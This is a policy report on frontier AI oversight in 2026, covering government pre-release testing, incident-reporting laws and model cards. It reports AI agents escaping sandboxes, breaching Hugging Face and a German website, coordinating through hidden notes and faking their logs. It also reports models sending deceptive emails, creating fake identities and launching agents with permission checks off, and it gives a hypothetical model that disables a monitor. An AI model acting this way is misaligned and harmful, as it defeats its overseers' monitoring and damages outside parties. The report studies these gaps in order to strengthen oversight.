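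The order creates no right that a company or a member of the public could enforce against the government. It also does not require publication of test results or specify what should happen if a model does badly.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August officials presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. The public knows about it largely from people familiar with the meeting and from press reports.

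According to the accounts Nolan collects, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A closed model is one that customers can use only through its developer's service. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If so, a company that wants to avoid review could argue that its model doesn't qualify. Several officials from across the administration, rather than a single agency, would run the review.

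The framework reportedly also requires companies to hold a submitted model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail and limit their own employees' use of it. The limit on employee use is unusual, because most rules on frontier AI barely address internal deployment, and it could discourage companies from taking part. An AI developer whose engineers rely on its newest model to write code would lose some of that help for up to a month, while a rival that stayed out would not. A company could shorten the restriction by submitting the model only a few days before release.

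Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can download a copy and remove its safeguards. The framework therefore excludes the Chinese models that most worry American officials, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over those companies. The omission matters more for American open-weight developers. They cannot recall a model once they have published it, so testing before release is the last chance to act on a dangerous finding. Some of these companies do not know whether they may submit a model, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

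Critics disagree about whether the scheme is too weak or too strong. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned of a "de facto licensing regime". He has a point, since a company that hopes for government contracts may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. The scheme's strength depends largely on what happens to a company that declines, which outsiders do not know because they have not seen the rulebook.

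### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI, the centre with the testing agreements, has only a small formal role in the June order. Section 3 gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department must be consulted through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI.

The White House has meanwhile developed closer ties to the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report in The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)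 reports that two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

CAISSI was already in a weak position. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April a new director lost the job within days, his replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

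Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Supporters of the change reply that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The Associated Press reported no case in which officials had changed a result, and the pause in publication became known before the reports about White House supervision. A staff shortage or the classified work could also explain the pause.

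The pause matters to the public whatever its cause. Even if a developer gave CAISI everything its testers asked for, on time and in good faith, people outside the government would learn nothing from the test. Other governments would depend on Washington to share the results.

### The September 2026 withholding

In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, to test before release. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

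On 22 September Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and de Zoete publicly acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's model.

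A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The policy has some logic, since a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is sensitive, and a government may want to repair its own systems before more people can use it. But it put AISI, by far the better-funded tester, second in the queue, so AISI started later or not at all.

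The request resembles the June order, under which the American government sees a model before other trusted partners do. The order makes no provision for foreign governments. If American officials took the full 30 days and the company released the model the next day, British testers would have no chance to test it before release, even though nobody had refused them access.

The evidence is clearest for Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the September launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, but neither company had replied to his questions. Stan names only Mythos 5.1 as a model Anthropic had held back, and writes that the company "appears" to have complied with the request. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

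Accounts also differ on how forceful the White House was. Politico described a request, while *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) said the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing. Anthropic could have refused a request, but after its dispute with the Pentagon, it had reason to avoid another quarrel with the administration.

The restriction did not last long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher says the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for this. The Straits Times reported that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the Telegraph's report.

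The AI Security Institute's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is firmer evidence that access resumed. The institute had a pre-release version by 10 November, a month after the reported reversal, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. The version had its cyber safeguards off, so OpenAI had provided more than early access to the public product. The institute writes that it expects to test other companies' frontier models in future, so its December report confirms renewed access to OpenAI's models but not to Anthropic's or Google's.

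Nothing in these events suggests that Anthropic had become less willing to work with AISI, so British officials watching only for declining goodwill at the company would have had no warning that they would lose access. Because the UK had no legal right to access, it relied on a minister's lobbying to get it back.

Burnham has since called for stronger checks. On 30 November he set out four principles for AI, including that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively, perhaps by working inside the companies. He presented the principles as a starting point for discussion before the UK takes over the G20 presidency, so AISI's access still depends on developers' consent.

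### If access ended

If developers stopped giving AISI models before release, the institute could still test many of them afterwards. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published on 1 December. If it had started on launch day and worked at the same pace, it would have published about a week later than it did.

The quality of the evidence would suffer more. A customer's version has its safeguards on, so testers would first have to get past them. If they then broke into Zero Energy, they would have shown that the danger was real. If they failed, they could not tell whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguards had held. Testing after release therefore gives a lower limit on what a model can do, and that limit is least informative when the safeguards are good. The model's full abilities still matter because safeguards can fail later, thieves can steal the model, and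 the developer's own staff may use a version without safeguards.

Without the developer's cooperation, government testers would have no access to some models. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, so AISI could not have bought access, nor could it buy access to a model that a company uses only internally. Testers can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards without asking anyone, but only after the model is public and everyone else can do the same.

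Without testing before release, developers would lose the chance to fix weaknesses before customers used their models, and the authorities would have less time to prepare. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. Burnham said that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, so even a few days' warning could be useful.

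How much AISI could recover, and how soon anyone would notice, depends on which of the four decisions the developer changed:

| What the developer does | What testing after release can recover | How soon outsiders would know |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to take part | A lower limit on the model's abilities if it goes on sale, and nothing if it stays private | AISI knows by launch, but the public may depend on a leak or an official statement |
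| Provides only the version with safeguards on | Little, since customers get the same version | AISI knows what it lacks if it asked for more, but may not know of other internal versions |
| Provides the model a few days before launch | The results of longer tests, but too late for repairs before launch | AISI knows at once, and the public knows if the report includes dates |
| Misdescribes the model or supplies a weaker one | Signs of a mismatch, if AISI repeats its tests on the released version | Weeks after launch at best, and possibly never |

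The September case was easy to detect because Anthropic mentioned the restriction in its announcement, officials talked to reporters and AISI's director acknowledged the gap. A substituted model would be much harder to detect. AISI could repeat its tests after launch and find that the released model did better than the one it had received, but further training in the final weeks before launch would produce the same result. AISI would need the developer's training records to tell the two apart.

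## Reporting of AI incidents

Even good pre-release testing will miss some dangers, and governments rely on incident reports to learn about them. An official who receives a report usually has only the company's account of what happened.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is an event in which something went wrong but no harm followed. The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance that it seeks to align the EU's incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible.

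If a developer lets all its AI agents share one password for an internal system, that is a hazard. If an agent uses the password to access something it shouldn't and staff cut it off in time, the company has had a near miss. If the agent breaks into another firm's computers, that is an incident.

Near misses often have the same causes as incidents, so studying them is a less harmful way to learn. But outsiders have difficulty collecting reports of them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harms from AI systems already in use.

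### From detection to report

In April, the model built by the hypothetical developer Northlight switched off a monitoring program to finish a task sooner. Northlight would have to make several decisions on its own before any official could read about the incident.

Northlight decides what its systems record and how long it keeps the records. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice acknowledge that they need to keep track of relevant information before they learn of a serious incident, because by then it is often scattered and may be lost. An engineer then has to notice the incident and treat it as a safety matter rather than a software bug. If the engineer reports it, a manager decides whether to stop the work and how far to investigate. A shallow investigation could leave the company genuinely unaware of the worst of what happened.

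Next, the company's lawyers compare the episode with the legal definition. Under California's SB 53, a model's subversion of its developer's monitoring counts as a "critical safety incident" only if the model used "deceptive techniques", did so outside a test designed to elicit them, and did so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Northlight could argue that its model switched the program off openly, or that disabling one monitor on a coding task does not demonstrate such an increase in risk. If the company concludes that the episode does not qualify, no official learns that the question came up.

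If Northlight concludes that the incident qualifies, it still has considerable control over when it reports, because California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the critical safety incident. Northlight also writes the report, for which the state asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use. The company may add what it learns later but does not have to. Unless someone else has told them about the incident, officials cannot start asking questions until they receive the report.

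### The rules in California, New York and the EU

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, which count only if they result in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth is the deception category that Northlight's lawyers considered. If thieves copied a company's most dangerous model, the company would therefore not have to report the theft under this provision as long as nobody had been hurt.

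The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories but gives companies less time. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, or after learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that it did. On paper, the second condition prevents a company from delaying the deadline by putting off its own conclusion.

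The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to report "serious incidents", and the Code sets the deadlines for companies that sign it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these as 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code covers more than the American laws do, including harm to fundamental rights and the environment. But the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident, which gives companies some leeway. The Code includes near misses only as supporting data in reports of serious incidents.

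| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | The same four kinds | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
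| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2028 | Reports fall under the AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025, with EU enforcement due from August 2026 |

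California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws, though officials may pass them to other parts of government. New York is still preparing to apply its law. It opened registration for developers on 10 November, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's new office can write rules requiring more information after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in the summer of 2026, when the most serious incidents so far came to light.

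### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the first signs to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store and looking for ways onto the internet. An internal team saw some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call linked it to a test of hacking skills but advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked the software store offline, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. The company closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

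Hugging Face detected the breach without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose AI was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's report dates its detection of suspicious activity to 19 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. Public disclosure therefore came two days after OpenAI's stated detection date and eight days after the break-in ended, but about eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents getting online without permission.

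OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, the company was unaware of the breach until Hugging Face's post. By OpenAI's own dates, it detected the activity three days after the post appeared, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. It is unclear from these accounts whether OpenAI would have found the breach without the post.

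California took the view that its law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached the same view, more tentatively, in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Only the deception category could apply, because nobody had been injured and the financial damage was limited. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. The law's exception for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to establish was a material increase in catastrophic risk.

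In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the argument that the agents were deceptive. Even with this later evidence, California could still have decided that the breach did not show enough catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena had already objected that SB 53 gets the order wrong, because a company may need detailed findings to know whether it must report, and reports are meant to produce those findings.

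OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was much more detailed than anything SB 53 would have required, but the company decided its scope. METR and Redwood could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. So outsiders have independent evidence about what the agents did, but depend mostly on OpenAI for information about what its staff knew in May.

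In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had written on 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face breach. The website incident may well have been less severe and smaller in scale, but OpenAI made that judgement itself, and the public learned of the case from reporters more than three months after it happened.

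### Incidents in outside tests

In late July, Anthropic disclosed the incidents it had found in its transcript search. Meta disclosed an incident in the first week of August. Nolan reports that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 gained unintended internet access during a security evaluation, broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Irregular, which runs such evaluations, had misconfigured the test environment. Irregular said the fault was of the same type that Anthropic had disclosed and stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

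Anthropic found its incidents by going through stored records, so it had apparently missed them when they happened. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not limit the total delay between an incident and its disclosure, because an incident may go unnoticed for a long time. In Meta's case, a second company, Irregular, had some of the evidence, but a contractor that depends on developers for work may hesitate to disclose an incident before they do. None of these incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Even if the organisations whose systems the models entered had noticed the intrusions, they would have had trouble working out which company's model was responsible, as Hugging Face did.

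AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against outsiders in its July tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute found these actions itself and made them public by early August. GitHub or the recipients might have noticed something suspicious, but they could not have known that a government test was behind it.

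SB 53 may not have covered these actions either. Its deception category applies only when a model deceives its own developer, so deceiving anyone else is covered only if the harm is severe enough to fit another category. AISI itself had no duty to report under the law because it is not a developer.

### Proposals for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk. That would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking skills, and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. The Hugging Face breach would easily qualify, and the alert of 27 June might too.

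A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services has defended the narrower approach, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Too many minor reports could overwhelm a small office, and companies that have to report whatever they find may look less hard. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and a short initial notice when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. They would also set minimum standards for companies' risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid a duty to report by skipping the assessment. This would make it harder for companies to hide evidence by claiming it doesn't exist, the problem Dye identified. Even with minimum standards, staff could still fail to recognise an unfamiliar warning sign, as OpenAI's staff did in May and June.

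Kolt and colleagues go further, proposing that developers tell governments about their current and planned training runs, the harms and near misses they have seen, and their safeguards. Other developers and independent experts would receive the information about risks and safeguards, but not the commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own.

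This condition gives companies a selfish reason to take part, which could help if goodwill faded. Anthropic's search shows that one developer can learn something important from another's failure. But the company with the most advanced model, whose failure to report would do the most damage, probably has the least to learn from the others. A company could also contribute just enough to keep receiving reports.

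Reports are also of little use if they stay with an agency that cannot act on them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Arnold and Llerena add that the AI Act allows the EU to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Better sharing would make each report more useful, but it would not produce reports that companies had decided not to file.

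### The comparison with aviation

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its pilots about the problem, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

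The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, collects confidential accounts of mistakes and dangerous situations from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. It runs the system instead of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, because NASA has no power to punish anyone. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the regulator will generally waive the penalty, though it may still record the violation. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

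An AI incident reporting system could borrow much from aviation's, starting with a recipient that does not punish those who report. The EU's Code has a modest equivalent, a statement that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Anonymity would be harder to provide, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a reader could often guess which company had filed a report even with the names removed. Immunity would also protect developers less. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the regulator controls, while a developer also fears lawsuits, losing customers and helping its rivals, which a regulator's promise not to impose a penalty would not prevent.

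The comparison with aviation is weakest for incidents that nobody reports. A missing airliner is obvious, and investigators can study the wreckage, the flight recorders and the radar data. NASA's system adds near misses to a public record of crashes that would exist even if every pilot stopped writing to NASA. But if an AI agent defeats its developer's monitoring and affects nothing outside the company, the only record may be a log that the developer owns.

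### What a fall in reports would mean

NASA cautions against using the reports it receives to calculate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. The same caution applies to AI incident reports even where reporting is compulsory, since companies still have to notice incidents and classify them.

A regulator that sees only the total number of reported incidents cannot tell whether a fall is due to fewer incidents, less disclosure or less monitoring. Suppose frontier developers have 100 reportable incidents in a year, notice 50 and report 40, then report only 20 the next year. Incidents may have halved, with developers noticing and reporting the same proportions as before. Developers may instead have had another 100 incidents and again noticed 50, but reported only 20. Or they may have cut back their monitoring and noticed only 25 of 100 incidents, then reported 20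 of those, the same share of noticed incidents as the year before.

A rise in reported incidents is just as hard to interpret. Several disclosures came within about three weeks in the summer of 2026, partly because companies had started looking for incidents. The total also depends on how incidents are counted. AISI, for example, attributed its 19 actions to a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents.

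A regulator could better judge how fully companies report incidents by checking their reports against incidents that outsiders discovered independently. If outsiders found ten incidents and companies had already reported eight of them, that would suggest good reporting. A drop to four out of ten the following year would suggest that reporting had worsened. This method would probably make companies look more candid than they are, because outsiders can find only incidents that leave traces outside the company, and companies have the most reason to report those.

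If California received no incident reports, it would be hard to tell whether companies were complying with SB 53. The law defines incidents so narrowly that a company could file nothing for years without breaking it. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### If reporting stopped

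Without developers' voluntary disclosures, governments and the public would have learned little about the AI incidents of summer 2026 beyond what victims, AISI and reporters found for themselves. Hugging Face would have known that an unidentified AI agent had broken in, but not that the agent came from a company's internal test, so regulators and other developers would not have known to check for the same fault. Anthropic might never have searched its transcripts. Makers and users of vulnerable software would also have missed warnings. OpenAI told one software maker about a flaw its agents had exploited, and promised to notify the owners of services whose accounts the agents had entered.

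How soon anyone noticed that incidents were going unreported would depend on whom they affected. Hugging Face announced its breach three days after the intrusion ended, so a serious attack on a well-defended company might become public within a week, although its origin might not. The German website case took months to become public and needed reporters with sources. An incident confined to a developer's own servers might never become public.

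Official statistics would take even longer. New York's office will publish its first summary in January 2028, so if a developer stopped reporting early in 2027, the public would wait almost a year for the total. That total would not include company names, so readers could not tell whether the developer had stopped reporting or had no incidents to report.

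## Model cards and published safety reports

A model card names the company it covers, unlike New York's yearly incident summary. But the developer writes the card, and outsiders can check only some of its contents.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted developers to publish a short record with each model so that buyers, policymakers and other developers could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists some of the nine sections they suggested, including training data, how the developer measured performance, and ethical considerations. One of their two example cards, for a model that detects smiles, gave error rates separately by age and gender because a good average can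 hide poor results for one group.

These cards were only a page or two long. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), Mitchell and colleagues recognised that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer. A sceptic could at least check a smile detector's card by trying the model on some photographs.

The system cards of late 2026 are far longer and deal mostly with danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and hacking and is open only to vetted users. The card covers catastrophic risks, hacking, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model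 behaves as its developer intends), the model's own welfare, and general capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers many of the same subjects and adds a section on internal deployment and a log of later changes. OpenAI published it on 17 November, the day it released the models (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

### Which claims outsiders can check

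Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. Anyone who pays for Fable 5.1 can check some of the results, such as its scores on public benchmarks, how often it refuses harmless requests and how often it gets facts wrong. Customers could also confirm Anthropic's report that the model matches or beats its predecessor, Fable 5, on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. They would need to copy the company's set-up, which can affect results. Anthropic found, for example, that the model handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to each conversation. Some comparisons also become harder to check over time. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but an outsider could now test that only against Fable 5 results saved in June.

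Outsiders need special access to check other claims, because Fable's safeguards block attempts to test its most dangerous skills. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Checking that judgment also requires specialists who can assess the model's answers. To test automated influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version that ordinary customers cannot get. METR tested the model's ability to do AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk was low.

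The September card has no section on testing by AISI, which did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic's card for the next version has one, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). AISI had therefore probably regained access to Anthropic's models by early November.

Outsiders cannot check claims that rest on records only Anthropic holds. Anthropic reports that during internal use Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched other agents with permission checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. Without the logs, an outsider cannot confirm that rate or know what the monitors missed. Anthropic also reports that monitoring found no long-term strategic deception,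 but this is less reassuring because the model was among the most capable the company had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra similarly reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison comes from a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and only OpenAI has the tasks and the flags.

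Readers might be unable to check a safety report's conclusion even if they could check every figure in it. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical risk, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed it. He disagreed with the company's decision on a threshold for autonomy. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

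The September card contains plenty of unflattering material. Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. These admissions are a reason to believe the published results, but readers cannot tell whether Anthropic left out worse ones.

### Late, thin and missing reports

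Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, Beatrice Nolan and Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the missing safety report appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google had told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. By 17 April, Google had published a report, which an AI governance expert described to Fortune as "meager" and "worrisome".

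On 29 August, Fortune reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay. According to TIME, Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks, including by AISI and other outside testers.

The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. The public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google could postpone the card by calling the model experimental. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because the model was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a card six weeks later, on 20 August.

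A long card can still cover a particular subject only briefly. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on internal deployment takes up less than a page (p. 7), while about 28 pages cover monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the equivalent section of the November card in a few words: OpenAI had been using the models internally, with controls similar to those on external use. However, he skips what he does not consider new or important, so the section may contain more detail than his summary.

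Developers also edit cards after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and two days later it corrected several labels and revised its description of one set of safeguards. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier version of those safeguards, which it said was no longer relevant. The new version lists these changes. Outsiders who have kept the old text can also catch unannounced edits. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to published documents, has compared versions of an OpenAI card page. Outsiders can't use such comparisons to find what a developer left out of the first version.

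### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford have tried to measure how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each, covering areas such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. The researchers assessed one flagship model per company. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports, and the Stanford team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

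The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM came top with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher than the rest, especially on the data, labour and computing behind their models.

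The fall in the average probably overstates the decline in openness, because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The added companies cannot explain why Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 or the French developer Mistral's from 55 to 18, but the new indicators may partly explain those drops. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency currently depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and little on industry-wide incentives.

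The score is only a rough guide for governments worried about dangerous models. IBM leads the index but is not a frontier developer, and a company can earn points for describing its data or customers without revealing much about dangerous capabilities. The 2025 edition assessed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which their developers have since replaced several times. The index also depends partly on companies' cooperation. For the 2024 edition, companies gave the researchers previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 indicators each, which helped raise their scores.

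### Models used only inside the company

Developers publish model cards when they release models, so a company may use a model internally for months before publishing its card, as in the Northlight example. If the company never releases the model, it may never publish a card.

Some companies have described internal work in other documents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of Mythos Preview before using the model widely inside the company. Both companies decided for themselves what to disclose and when.

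Charnock and colleagues propose making such disclosures regular. Their 2026 proposal covers any model that does "privileged" work inside a developer, such as writing research code, generating training data or evaluating other models. It includes models that customers can also use, because a model with access to a company's training systems can do damage there that it could not do in a chat window.

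The suggested questions for developers cover four subjects. On capabilities, a developer would report how its internal models compare with its public ones and what share of its computing power the internal models use. On usage, it would describe what tasks those models do and how long they work without human direction. On safety, it would explain its safeguards and how it has tried to defeat them. On governance, it would state which uses it prohibits, who has access and how it reviews its rules.

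Charnock and colleagues recognise that answering everything would be a burden, so they pick out four questions as the most useful for the least cost and risk:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- Broadly, how do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
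- What proportion of changes to the systems that train its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The answer to the fourth question would best show whether people still control how the company builds its next model. If AI agents write most changes and experts review few of them, an error or sabotage could reach later models before anyone notices.

Developers would report after any significant change in internal use and at least every 90 days. They could put the answers in system cards, but Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate, regular report. A card might cover only the internal work that contributed to the released model, and a separate report could continue even if the developer stopped publishing cards.

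#### Worries about secrecy

The strongest objection is that these answers could help rivals, thieves or the models themselves. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research could reveal a company's strategy and prompt competitors to speed up. A detailed account of a monitoring system could show a misaligned model how to avoid it.

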